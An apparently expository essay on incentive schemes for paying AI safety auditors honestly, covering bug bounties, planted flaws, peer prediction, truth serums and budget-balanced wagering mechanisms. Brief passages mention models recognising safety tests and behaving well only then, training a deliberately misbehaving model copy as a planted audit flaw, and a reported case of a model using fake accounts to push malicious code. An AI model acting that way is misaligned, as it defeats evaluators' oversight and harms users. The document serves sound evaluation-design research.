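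Reproducing an attack shows that it works, but not how serious it is. Anthropic sets the reward by an internal rubric, at its "sole criteria and discretion", and OpenAI has similar freedom in rewarding partial successes. A fixed list of questions limits this freedom but can't remove it, since someone still has to decide how harmful the answers are. Anthropic says the field has no agreed framework for describing a jailbreak's severity. A hunter who expects the payer to underrate her work has less reason to submit it.

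Many safety problems also fall outside companies' reporting rules. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36 per cent had no channel for reporting flaws. Where policies dealt with particular AI problems, 90 per cent accepted reports of model extraction (an outsider copying a model by querying it), 45 per cent accepted reports of harmful output, 27 per cent jailbreaks, and 17 per cent false statements by the model.

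### What happened when Google paid more

In July 2024 Google made the first substantial increase since 2013 to the rewards in its main bug bounty programme. The maximum for flaws in the most sensitive systems, which Google calls Tier 0, rose from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards in the lowest tier stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) examines the 957 distinct bugs that 487 people reported to the programme in 2023 and 2024.

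Reports rose by about 13 a month, or 37 per cent. It isn't clear that the money caused the increase. When Wang and colleagues looked for a sudden jump in July 2024, their best estimate was 10 extra bugs a month, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 8 fewer to 28 more.

The evidence is better for valuable bugs. Tier 0 reports increased by three a month, and the jump in July was statistically significant. Reports that Google's reviewers marked as exceptionally good rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, and the average payment for them rose from about $5,100 to $13,000. Two Google programmes that left their rewards unchanged had no significant rise in any type of bug. Wang and colleagues warn that some outside event could explain part of the difference.

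The number of newcomers hardly changed. Experienced hunters turned to more valuable targets, and a small group of unusually productive people joined. For an AI developer, this suggests that higher bounties mostly buy experts' attention. The study can't separate new effort from old finds that hunters had held back, although few can have been waiting for a rise after a decade of stable rewards.

Hunters in 2024 also did most of the work by hand. Wang and colleagues describe how poor AI-written reports flooded bounty programmes in 2025 and sometimes overwhelmed reviewers. Fake reports earn nothing, but reviewers still have to spend time identifying them.

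### Planting a flaw

A developer that can't wait for the truth to emerge can sometimes plant a flaw, so that it already knows the right answer. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes that companies hide a flaw in a system and pay whoever finds it. The aim is to get more people to search, since a prize for a real flaw is a weak incentive when the flaw may not exist.

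Suppose a search costs Ana $2,000 and the developer has $10,000 for prizes. If a real flaw exists with probability 0.2 and she would find it 80 per cent of the time, a $10,000 prize for finding it is worth only $1,600 to her on average, so she doesn't search. If the developer instead puts $1,000 on a planted flaw that any searcher is sure to find and leaves $9,000 for the real one, the two prizes are worth $2,440 together, so she searches. With $13,000 for prizes, the developer wouldn't need the planted flaw. Gersbach and colleagues find more generally that planting helps when the budget is small, when real flaws are likely, or when the developer values finding them highly. One planted flaw is enough, because planted flaws are useful only as incentives and the easiest one to find gives the most incentive per dollar.

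In the model, a single search can turn up every flaw, planted or real, but an actual hunter might stop after finding an easy one. The model also covers only whether people search, and assumes that they report what they find.

Planted flaws could still encourage honesty if auditors can't tell them from real ones. Suppose half the flaws Ana finds are plants, and she earns a bonus for each plant she reports. When she hides a flaw, she has an even chance of losing the bonus, so a bonus above $600 outweighs $300 in future work. The developer doesn't need Ben's opinion or need to know whether the model has any real flaws. It could train a copy of the model to misbehave in a chosen way and give the auditors that copy. The hard part would be making the planted behaviour look natural, because an auditor who recognised it could report the plants and hide the real flaws.

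### Which safety findings can be checked, and how soon

| Finding | How the developer could check it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak works on a fixed set of questions | Run it on a saved copy of the model and grade the answers | Hours or days |
| An attack hijacks an agent at least half the time | Repeat the attack a few dozen times | About a day |
| A specified test has a 30 per cent chance of finding a behaviour | Run the test | Days or weeks |
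| The model will cause a given number of reported incidents in a year | Release the model and count | A year, and never if the developer holds it back |
| The model has no serious flaw | Keep looking, which can refute the claim but not confirm it | No fixed date |
| The model will contribute to a catastrophe | Wait | Too late to pay anyone |

The times are rough estimates, and rare behaviour takes longer to check. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, a checker needs about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A checker who gives up after 1,000 runs will probably conclude that an honest auditor was wrong.

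Bounties and scoring rules suit the first three rows, which include much of what auditors do when they attack a model. The judgements that matter most for a decision to release are in the lower rows. A developer can often move such a judgement up the table by asking a narrower question. For example, it can ask Ana how likely a named team is to find a way around the safeguards within four weeks, using a saved copy of the model, instead of asking her whether the model is safe.

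A scoring rule would make Ana honest only about that question. If she thinks the model has a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous, and the team would discover the danger half the time, her honest answer is 0.1. A developer that treats 0.1 as the risk of releasing the model has halved Ana's estimate of that risk, and the error grows if the model can hide its behaviour from testers.

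## Does the developer know what the auditors believe?

When a developer can't check a finding later, it has to compare Ana's report with Ben's. The comparison gives Ana a reason to be honest only if the developer roughly knows her probabilities. Lehmann points out that the developer then has to know the auditors' prior and how they revise it after a test.

### Do informed people share a prior?

The common prior assumption owes much of its standing to the game theorist Robert Aumann. In 1976 he proved that if two people share a prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge between them, those probabilities must be equal. He later defended the assumption, arguing that people who had observed exactly the same things would have no basis for different probabilities. Stephen Morris replied in 1995 that rational people may start with different priors. In 1998 Faruk Gul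 objected that a prior describes what people believed before they had learned anything, and that most real situations never had such a moment. Kojevnikov and Song (2026), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, report the critics' view that the assumption is "neither plausible nor meaningful" as a picture of what players believe.

Kojevnikov and Song call beliefs consistent if a single starting distribution could have produced all of them. In the running example, Ana has a prior of 0.2 and thinks that a flag rather than a clear from her own test multiplies the odds of a flag from Ben by 3.25. If their beliefs were consistent, Ben would have to give the same figure for the effect of his flag on the odds of hers. With a prior of 0.05, his figure is 1.67, so their beliefs are inconsistent, and no difference in what they have observed could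 explain them. Kojevnikov and Song prove that equilibria still exist in a wide class of games with inconsistent beliefs, including games like this one with finitely many signals and reports, but these equilibria are not guaranteed to be honest.

Some designers of payment schemes defend a weaker form of the assumption. Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic (2017), in *Peer Truth Serum*, say they know of many settings in which people start from the same beliefs, but none in which they would all revise them in the same way. But *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) points out that people can share a prior without knowing what it is. If two people predict an election from how their acquaintances voted, and they have many acquaintances in common but don't know which, they can infer nothing from having a common prior.

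Informed people disagree about AI risk, sometimes after reading the same document. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (aims their developer never intended) that the company didn't know about. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), worked only from the internal version of that report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers also saw extensive non-public data. They too agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the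 models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

None of this proves that the two sides have different priors. Anthropic's staff may know things that METR doesn't, and a company's public report is shaped by more than the company's beliefs. METR says its researchers and Anthropic's are both very uncertain about how to combine the evidence. A developer would still be unwise to write a contract that works only if its auditors share its view.

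Auditors can also disagree about what a test result means. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes such a dispute between Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute. Both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, but they disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because the models detected that they were being tested. If the models detected the test, good behavior during it is much weaker evidence that they are safe.

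### What a wrong prior does to the payments

Under the original peer-prediction payments, an auditor expects to earn more by reporting a flag exactly when she thinks the chance that Ben will report one is above 0.368. Suppose the developer keeps those payments but hires auditors whose priors differ from its own and who agree with it about everything else.

| Auditor's own prior of "unsafe" | Chance of a flag from Ben before her test | After she sees a flag | After she sees a clear | What pays her best |
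|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (the optimist) | 0.23 | 0.304 | 0.208 | Always report a clear |
| 0.2 (Ana) | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.235 | Report what she saw |
| 0.7 (the pessimist) | 0.62 | 0.742 | 0.421 | Always report a flag |

The optimist who sees a flag expects $500 from reporting it and $567 from falsely reporting a clear. The pessimist who sees a clear expects $443 from reporting it and $500 from falsely reporting a flag. Scaling up all the payments makes this worse because it increases the gain from lying by the same factor.

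The method tolerates a good deal of disagreement about the prior alone. Any auditor whose prior is between about 0.09 and 0.61 does best to report honestly. Doubts about the tests can more easily give her a reason to misreport. Suppose she shares the prior of 0.2 but thinks that a test catches an unsafe model only half the time, because the model often recognises the test. After seeing a flag, she puts the chance that Ben also sees one at 0.315, and reporting a clear pays her $555.

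Ana may also hide a flag because of what she thinks Ben believes, even if her own views on the model match the developer's exactly. Suppose she suspects that he is an optimist who will report a clear whatever he sees. Once she puts the chance of this above about 26 per cent, her forecast after a flag drops below 0.368.

Changing the payments can't solve the problem for everyone. If Ana's pay depends only on the two reports, what she gains by reporting a flag instead of a clear is a straight-line function of the chance that Ben reports a flag. To keep both the optimist and the pessimist honest, this gain would have to be negative at 0.208, positive at 0.304 and negative again at 0.421, which is impossible because a straight line can't change sign twice. *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2018) states the general result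 that, for a single question, no scheme that collects only the findings can make everyone honest unless the designer knows something about their beliefs.

Disagreement doesn't prevent honesty if the developer knows about it. The developer could give the optimist her own payments, based on forecasts of 0.304 and 0.208, and she would be honest. Her incentive would be weaker than Ana's, though, because a lie would cost her only $19 and would cost Ana $140.

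### Learning the probabilities from past reports

Miller and colleagues suggested that the designer estimate the prior from earlier reports. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (2012), consider this circular, because the earlier reports are reliable only if people reported honestly without a scheme, in which case nobody needs one now. A developer can avoid this problem where it has checked its past findings, for example by rerunning tests on saved copies of earlier models.

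Faltings and colleagues use the record to set the payments. The developer publishes the share of past reports that were flags, and pays for a match in inverse proportion to how common that report has been. If 32 per cent of reports were flags, the developer pays a fixed sum divided by 0.32 for matching flags and the same sum divided by 0.68 for matching clears. Ana then does best to report a flag exactly when she thinks the chance that Ben will report one is above 0.32. Auditors who expected 0.32 before testing will all be honest, however much they trust the tests, because a flag raises their forecast and a clear lowers it. The optimist would still hide her flag, because it raises her forecast only to 0.304. Faltings and colleagues expect rational people to adopt a long public record as their own starting point. That seems reasonable for restaurant ratings, but less so for a new AI model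 that differs from everything in the record.

Where no such record exists, Radanovic and Faltings propose that the buyer, here the developer, find the right rate by trial. In the example, auditors are honest at any published rate between 0.235 and 0.5. Below that range they all report a flag, and above it they all report a clear. Honest auditors disagree 32 per cent of the time, so disagreement tells the developer that the rate is within the range. The number of dishonest reports grows only logarithmically with the number of auditors. But the method needs a long stream of auditors with the same beliefs about the same thing, and the most capable models have only a few auditors each.

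### Asking for forecasts along with findings

Auditors can also supply the missing information themselves. In 2004 Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each auditor reports her finding and also forecasts what share of the others will report a flag. The auditors must share a prior, but the developer doesn't have to know it. Witkowski and Parkes (2014), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, set out the score. One part rewards an accurate forecast. The other part, for the finding, is

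log( share of auditors who reported the same finding / typical forecast of that share ),

where the typical forecast is a geometric mean. A finding therefore scores well when it turns out to be more common than the auditors predicted.

Suppose a very large number of auditors test one model. If it is unsafe, 80 per cent of them report a flag. Auditors who saw a flag forecast that 50 per cent will report one, and those who saw a clear forecast 23.5 per cent, so the typical forecast is 43 per cent. A flag scores 0.62 and a clear scores −1.00. If the model is safe, 20 per cent report a flag against a typical forecast of 27 per cent, so a flag scores −0.31 and a clear scores 0.13. After seeing a flag, Ana thinks the two cases equally likely, so she expects to score 0.15 if she reports honestly and −0.44 if she lies. After seeing a clear, she expects 0.06 if she reports honestly and −0.26 if she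 lies.

The method can fail in small groups. In an example with three people, Witkowski and Parkes find that an honest report earns an average score of −0.45, while a lie earns 0.30. The minimum group size depends on the prior, which the developer doesn't know. An auditor who forecasts exactly 0 or 1 can also lose an unlimited amount.

The robust version by Witkowski and Parkes works for any group of three or more. Suppose the developer hires a third auditor, Cara. The mechanism moves Ben's forecast up if Ana reports a flag, or down by the same distance if she reports a clear, then scores the result against Cara's report by the quadratic rule. Ana earns more, on average, when the adjusted forecast is closer to the true chance that Cara reports a flag, so moving up is better for her whenever that chance is above Ben's forecast.

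| What Ben saw | Ben's forecast | Chance of a flag from Cara if Ana saw a flag | Chance of a flag from Cara if Ana saw a clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Clear | 0.235 | 0.32 | 0.209 |

In both rows, Ana's flag puts the true chance above Ben's forecast and her clear puts it below. So she does best by reporting honestly, and the developer never has to work out any of these numbers. A separate payment for the accuracy of her own forecast gives Ana a reason to report that forecast honestly too. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extends the method to findings with more than two possible values.

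The auditors still have to share a prior. If Ana is the optimist and knows that Ben and Cara start from 0.2, she estimates the chance of a flag from Cara at 0.47 when she and Ben have both seen one, and at 0.23 when only she has. Both figures are below Ben's forecast, so she does better by hiding her flag.

### A forecast before the test and another after it

In their work on peer prediction without a common prior, Witkowski and Parkes drop this requirement too, by comparing each auditor's opinion with her own earlier one. The developer asks Ana how likely Ben is to find a flag before she tests the model and again afterward. If her forecast has risen, the developer infers that she saw a flag, and if it has fallen, that she saw a clear. It scores both her forecasts against the signal it infers from Ben's forecasts.

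This lets the developer correctly infer the optimist's flag. Her forecast rises from 0.23 before the test to 0.304 after it, although 0.304 is still low by the developer's standards. The pessimist's forecast falls from 0.62 to 0.421, so the developer correctly infers a clear. Neither has a reason to misstate her forecasts, because the signal that the developer infers from them affects only Ben's score.

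If the developer asked Ana for her prior and her finding together after the test, she could truthfully report a prior of 0.2 and a clear, or falsely report a prior of 0.015 and a flag. Both answers would earn the same money because both imply a forecast of 0.235 about Ben. Asking for her prior before the test, when she signs the contract, would prevent this, though by then she may already have tried the model or talked to people who have.

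Ana doesn't need an opinion about Ben's prior, but she must expect him to be honest. She must also believe that whatever makes her test flag a model makes his more likely to flag it. As with the original method, this second condition can fail when she finds a flaw that Ben's tests overlook. If she discovers that the model behaves well only because it recognises those tests, she thinks Ben is less likely to report a flag, so her forecast falls and the developer records a clear.

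The incentive is also weak for an auditor whose forecast changes little. The optimist can hide her flag by stating a second forecast just below 0.23 instead of 0.304. Under the quadratic rule at $1,000 a point, this costs her $11, compared with $65 for Ana. The developer would have to pay her about $27,000 a point to outweigh $300 in future work.

Witkowski and Parkes also describe a version in which the second question is "flag or clear". The developer shifts the auditor's first forecast up for "flag" and down for "clear", much as it shifted Ben's in the robust truth serum. It then needs to know the smallest possible gap between an auditor's forecast after a flag and their forecast after a clear. For the optimist this gap is about 0.1. Both versions work only for findings with two possible values.

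### Several similar models instead of one

If the auditors test several models, the developer can learn from their reports how one auditor's findings relate to the other's. *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2019) gives a way to do this without any prior. Two auditors and four models are enough when each finding has two possible values.

The developer splits the four models into two pairs. For each pair it fills in a two-by-two table that counts how many models both auditors flagged, how many only Ana flagged, how many only Ben flagged, and how many both cleared. It then calculates the table's determinant:

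(both flagged × both cleared) − (only Ana flagged × only Ben flagged).

Finally, it multiplies the two determinants and pays Ana that number of points. Because each determinant comes from a pair of models, it can take only three values.

| Reports on one pair of models | Determinant | Probability if both are honest |
|---|---|---|
| Both auditors flag the same model and clear the other | 1 | 0.166 |
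| Each auditor flags only the model that the other clears | −1 | 0.051 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0.782 |

If the auditors agree on one flag and one clear in each pair, Ana earns one point. If they do so in one pair but flag opposite models in the other, she loses a point. When both are honest, the average determinant is

2 × (0.16 × 0.52 − 0.16 × 0.16) = 0.115,

and since the two pairs are independent, the average payment is 0.115², or about 0.013 points.

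Now let Ana report a flag with probability α when she sees one and with probability β when she sees a clear. Honesty means α = 1 and β = 0. In matrix terms, her habit multiplies the table of joint probabilities by a matrix whose determinant is α − β. Determinants multiply, so the average for each pair changes by the factor α − β, and her average payment changes by

(α − β)².

This factor is never more than 1. If she hides half her flags, it falls to a quarter. It reaches 1 only if she is honest or reverses every report, and Kong's theorem allows for the second case. Ben's habit contributes a similar factor, which is never negative, so it can shrink Ana's payment but can't make a lie more profitable than the truth. Her prior doesn't enter the argument. The optimist and the pessimist expect different payments, but both do best to be honest.

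Kong calls this scheme "dominantly truthful", but in a weaker sense than the one used in the earlier proof that reports alone can't reward honesty under a dominant-strategy scheme. That proof required honesty to be best whatever Ben reported, including a fixed list such as flag, clear, flag, clear. If Ana knew that he would send that list, copying it would guarantee her a point, whatever she had seen. Kong rules this out by assuming that each auditor applies the same habit to every model and doesn't know which ones the other is about to flag. Honesty is then Ana's best choice against any such habit of Ben's, but only on average over what the two might see, so it can still lose her a point for a particular set of reports.

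The scheme also gives Ana no reward for honesty if Ben is lazy. If he reports a clear every time, both determinants are zero and she earns nothing, whatever she reports. This is in effect a flat fee. It is still better than the original peer-prediction method, under which a lazy Ben gives her a reason to hide her flags. Kong accepts that no scheme of this kind can make one auditor work when the others don't.

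The average payment is so small that a point must be worth about $181,000 to cover four tests at $600 each. An honest auditor would then receive nothing 95 per cent of the time, gain $181,000 about 3 per cent of the time, and lose the same amount 1.7 per cent of the time. A point must be worth even more when flags are rarer. If only 1 per cent of models are unsafe, and tests catch 80 per cent of those without any false alarms, it has to be worth about $15 million. A larger batch greatly reduces the value needed, because the counts grow. With 20 models and the example's original probabilities, about $450 a point covers the cost of testing.

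The developer would then need 20 models, or 20 questions about one model, that look alike to the auditors before testing starts. If the auditors can see a difference, they can base their reports on it instead of testing. Suppose one model in each pair of the four is visibly larger, and Ana and Ben each flag the larger ones without testing. Each earns a full point, about 75 times what honest testing earns on average.

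A later paper, *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2021), describes a family of such schemes and shows that the determinant may not be the best choice for a developer that wants to buy effort. Ideally, the developer would pay a fixed sum whenever the two auditors' reports are informative enough about each other, and nothing otherwise. Measuring this exactly would take infinitely many tasks, but schemes in the family come close with a finite number.

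### Auditors who care about more than the average

All the methods so far make honesty best for an auditor who cares only about her average payment. Under Kong's four-model scheme, reporting every model as clear always pays zero, while honesty brings a small chance of a huge gain and a smaller chance of an equally large loss. If she weighs losses more than about 1.8 times as heavily as gains, she prefers to report every model as clear.

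Zhang and colleagues look for a stronger guarantee, which they call stochastic dominance. For every amount t, an honest auditor must be at least as likely as a dishonest one to score t or more:

Pr(honest score ≥ t) ≥ Pr(any other score ≥ t).

An auditor who prefers a higher score to a lower one will then be honest, whether she is cautious, likes to gamble or only wants to reach a bonus threshold. This still assumes that the other auditor tells the truth.

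They find that no existing scheme meets this standard without strong assumptions about how the signals relate. Under the matching scheme, for example, Ana has a 16 per cent chance of the top payment of $2,000 if she reports honestly, but a 32 per cent chance if she always reports a flag. Always reporting a flag lowers her average payment from $840 to $640, but she will prefer it if she cares only about reaching $2,000.

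The lottery described earlier meets the standard, but it adds luck to the payment. Zhang and colleagues reduce the luck by dividing the questions into groups, holding a separate lottery for each, and averaging the results.

They also propose a new scheme, enforced agreement, for findings with two possible values. The developer fixes in advance how many flags it will count for each auditor, say five out of ten models. If Ana reports only three, the developer picks two of her clears at random and counts them as flags. Her score is the number of models on which she then matches Ben. She gains nothing by reporting extra clears, because the developer will turn some of them back into flags. Her best chance of matching Ben is to have the right models among the five, which requires reporting the ones she flagged. If she saw three flags, she averages 5.8 matches by reporting honestly, 5.5 by hiding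 one flag, and 5.0 by reporting ten clears.

The developer needs no prior for this. Ana only has to believe that Ben is more likely to flag a model she flagged than one she cleared, and the optimist and the pessimist both believe that. Even the optimist expects 5.3 matches from reporting honestly. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, requiring equal numbers of flags and clears rewarded effort more reliably than most other schemes that meet their standard, including some that use a known prior. As with Kong's scheme, the questions must look alike in advance, so a developer that wants one judgement about one model would do better to ask for forecasts before and after the test.

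## Can the payments fit a fixed budget?

A developer usually has to budget for an audit before anyone has tested the model. Most of the schemes so far make this hard. The matching scheme's cost depends on what the auditors report, and a scoring rule's cost depends on what the follow-up test finds.

The developer can divide a fixed sum among the auditors and still make honesty a dominant strategy if they care only about their pay and the developer can check their findings. If they also care whether the developer delays the release, this is generally impossible. The best-known impossibility theorem about budgets applies only to auditors who care about that decision.

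### Sharing a fixed sum by accuracy

Suppose n auditors each state a probability that the follow-up test will find the behaviour, and the developer scores each forecast by the quadratic rule, 2sx − x². It has a sum M to spend and pays each auditor

M/n + k × (her score − the average score of the others),

where k is the number of dollars per point.

The equal shares add up to M, so the payments total M if the remaining terms add up to zero. They do, because each auditor's score is added once, in her own payment, and subtracted with a weight of 1/(n − 1) in each of the other n − 1 payments.

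Honesty is a dominant strategy because Ana's report affects only her own score, not the others', and the quadratic rule rewards honesty. Ben's report changes how much she receives but not which report is best for her.

If the developer has $80,000 and pays $100,000 a point, the payments are as follows.

| | Ana, who says 0.3 | Ben, who says 0.1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test finds the behaviour | $72,000 | $8,000 | $80,000 |
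| It doesn't | $32,000 | $48,000 | $80,000 |

If Ana believes the probability is 0.3 and reports it, she expects $44,000. If she copied Ben's 0.1, she would get $40,000 for certain, so lying would lower her expected payment by $4,000, the same amount as under the scoring rule alone. Ben also expects $44,000 if he believes 0.1. Both expect more than half the budget because they disagree and the scheme is in effect a bet between them.

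Kilgour and Gerchak proposed this kind of rule in 2004. Lambert, Langford and colleagues extended it to people who stake different amounts of their own money in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (2008). Their rule compares each person's score with the group's stake-weighted average, and nobody can gain by splitting a stake between several false names. Under the simpler rule above, an auditor with two names would collect two equal shares, which matters in an open contest but not when the developer knows whom it has hired. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Wagering Mechanisms* (2014), a later version by the same group, also lets the buyer add a fixed sum to the stakes.

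Letting auditors choose their stakes can distort their reports slightly. In an example from Lambert and colleagues, one bettor knows nothing and always stakes $1, while another knows the answer and always stakes $10. A third stakes $10, but only when he knows the event won't happen. The ignorant bettor's forecast affects her payment more when the third bets, so she gives that case extra weight and reports 49.4 per cent instead of 50. A developer can avoid this by setting equal stakes itself.

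A fixed sum can also pay for effort. Suppose the auditors state the probability that the model is unsafe, and the truth comes out within a year. Testing moves Ana's estimate from 0.2 to either 0.5 or 0.059, which raises her expected score by 0.042 points. At $15,000 a point, this gain is worth $635 to her whatever Ben does, more than the $600 that testing costs. Raising k, the rate per point, doesn't change the total payment, so $1,200 would cover both auditors' costs on average. However, an auditor who wrongly cleared an unsafe model could owe about $8,900.

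Giving the whole sum to the most accurate auditor would also keep to the budget, but it would give auditors a reason to misreport. If Ana believes 0.3 and expects Ben to say 0.1, an honest forecast wins only if the test finds the behaviour, so she has a 30 per cent chance. If she says 0.05, she wins whenever the test finds nothing, which gives her a 70 per cent chance by her own estimate. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* describes the same problem in tournaments that reward only the top few places. In *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) look for ways to award a single prize while keeping forecasts truthful. One way is to hold a lottery for the whole sum, with each auditor's share as their chance of winning. With a suitable k, Ana would win 66 per cent of the time if the test found the behaviour and 46 per cent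 of the time if it didn't. Her overall chance would be 52 per cent if she were honest and 50 per cent if she copied Ben.

### Sure gains from disagreement

With three or more auditors, some of them can gain at the others' expense. *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players* (Chun and Shachter, 2012) gives an example in which two people put the chance of an event at 0.2 and 0.8. If Ana and Ben hold these beliefs and both report 0.5, then at $100,000 a point they receive $9,000 more between them than if they had reported honestly, whatever the test finds, and the money comes from Cara, the third auditor. Honesty is therefore not always best for a group whose members disagree, although Lambert and colleagues had written that their rule makes it best for groups as well as individuals.

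The gain grows with the square of the disagreement, so it would be only $1,000 for beliefs of 0.4 and 0.6. If all the auditors collude, they gain nothing, because the total is fixed. Two auditors therefore have no reason to coordinate when they are the only ones. When some auditors collude at the others' expense, the developer sees a false consensus, although under the quadratic rule the colluders' average forecast can stay the same.

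One auditor can do something similar alone, as Chen, Devanur and colleagues point out in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*. If Ana knows that Ben will say 0.2 and Cara 0.8, she can say 0.5 without testing anything and be certain to receive $9,000 more than an equal share. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes their remedy of comparing her score with the score of the others' combined forecast. If the developer averaged the others' forecasts, saying 0.5 would earn her nothing extra, but $13,500 of the budget would be left over. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026), which applies this family of rules to forecasts by language models, allows such leftovers and requires only that the organiser never lose money. A developer could also keep each forecast secret until all the auditors have submitted.

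The payments reveal the forecasts, though. If Ben receives $8,000 of the $80,000, he knows that Ana received the rest and can work out that she reported 0.3. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) shows that a fixed total is incompatible with a standard privacy guarantee unless each person's pay doesn't depend on her own report, as with a flat fee. It therefore uses payments that balance only on average.

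### A fixed sum without later evidence

When the developer can't check the findings, two auditors are too few for a fixed budget to reward honesty. The total is fixed, so any dollar Ana gains comes from Ben. Each auditor can guarantee a certain average payment by choosing a report at random with suitable odds, and the two guaranteed amounts add up to the whole budget. So when both are honest, neither can expect more than the guaranteed amount. An auditor who ignores her test result and reports at random with those odds does just as well as an honest one, so the payments give her no reason to be honest, or to test at all.

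Adding a third auditor solves this problem if the developer can rely on shared beliefs. The developer can use the peer-prediction method described earlier to score Ana's report against Ben's, Ben's against Cara's, and Cara's against Ana's. It then charges each reward to the auditor whose report did not affect it, so Cara pays for Ana's reward, Ana for Ben's, and Ben for Cara's. The total never changes because each reward is offset by an equal charge. Nobody can reduce her own charge by lying, so honesty is still best on average if the others are honest.

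### Auditors who care about the decision

An auditor may gain from a delay because it brings her another round of paid testing, or lose from it because she owns shares in the developer. Suppose two auditors, Ana and Ben, each value a delay at either 2 or −1, in thousands of dollars, with both values equally likely. The developer asks for their values and delays the release if the sum is positive, which happens unless both say −1.

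The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism makes honesty a dominant strategy by charging people for the effect of their reports on others. In its best-known version, the pivot tax, a person pays only if her report changes the decision, and she pays what the change costs everyone else. If Ana says 2 and Ben says −1, the developer delays, but without Ana's report it would have released the model. The delay costs Ben 1, so Ana pays 1. Ben's report didn't change the decision, so he pays nothing.

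The tax gives Ana a reason to want the decision that is best for her and Ben combined. Her gain from the decision, minus the tax, equals their combined gain minus an amount that depends only on Ben's report. Since the developer chooses the decision with the highest combined value, she does best to report her value honestly.

The tax leaves a surplus of 1 whenever the auditors differ. The developer can't give it to Ben, because if he wanted a delay and knew that Ana did too, he could claim −1, still get the delay, and collect the surplus. The developer can keep the money, which is enough if it only needs to cap its spending, because the pivot tax never requires a subsidy. But it would then profit whenever its auditors disagreed.

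Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that this difficulty is general. As d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet recount in *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979), only payments of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves type make honesty dominant while always producing the decision with the highest combined value. Usually no version of these payments adds up to a fixed total.

The theorem needs a wider range of possible values than 2 and −1. With only those two, the developer needs no payments, because an auditor who wants a delay can't do better than report 2, and one who doesn't can't do better than report −1. This changes if an auditor may also value a delay at 0.5. When the other auditor reports −1, she would be tempted to claim 2, because the honest sum of −0.5 would not lead to a delay.

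A fixed total is now impossible because of the limits it would place on Ana's pay. As before, for any given report from Ben, all of Ana's reports that lead to the same decision must pay her the same amount, and the same holds for Ben with Ana's report fixed. If Ana reports 2, the developer delays whatever Ben reports, so Ben's pay is the same for all his reports. Ana gets the rest of the budget, so her pay doesn't depend on his report either. If she reports −1, her pay is likewise the same for all of Ben's reports that lead to a release. Ana therefore receives one fixed amount after a delay and another after a release.

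Let c be how much less Ana receives after a delay than after a release. If she values a delay at 0.5 and Ben says −1, she must not gain by claiming 2, so c must be at least 0.5. If Ben says 0.5, she must not gain by claiming −1, so c can be at most 0.5. Ana must therefore receive exactly 0.5 less after a delay, and by the same argument so must Ben. Together they receive 1 less after a delay than after a release, so the total can't be fixed.

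There are exceptions, such as when everyone's preferences have a particular quadratic form. Green and Laffont found that the expected imbalance can become negligible in a large group, but this result is little help with two auditors.

### Balancing the budget with shared beliefs

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet showed that a developer can balance the budget if it requires only Bayesian truthfulness. In their expected-externality mechanism, each person receives a payment equal to the average effect of her report on the others, calculated from known probabilities. The others split this payment equally.

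If Ana says 2, the developer always delays, which is worth (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5 to Ben on average. If she says −1, the developer delays only when Ben says 2, which is worth 2/2 = 1 to him on average. Ben therefore pays her 0.5 if she says 2 and 1 if she says −1, and she pays him by the same rule. The table compares the net payments with the pivot tax.

| Ana's and Ben's values | Decision | Pivot tax: Ana, Ben | Expected externality: Ana, Ben |
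|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | Delay | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2 and −1 | Delay | −1, 0 | −0.5, +0.5 |
| −1 and 2 | Delay | 0, −1 | +0.5, −0.5 |
| −1 and −1 | Release | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The expected-externality payments always add up to zero, so the developer can add them to fixed fees without changing its total cost. But whether honesty is Ana's best choice depends on her beliefs about Ben. Suppose she values a delay at 2 and believes Ben does too with probability q. Leaving aside what she owes for Ben's report, she expects 2 + 0.5 from honesty and 2q + 1 from claiming −1. She expects more from lying when q is above 0.75, because she is fairly sure to get the delay anyway and can collect the larger payment.

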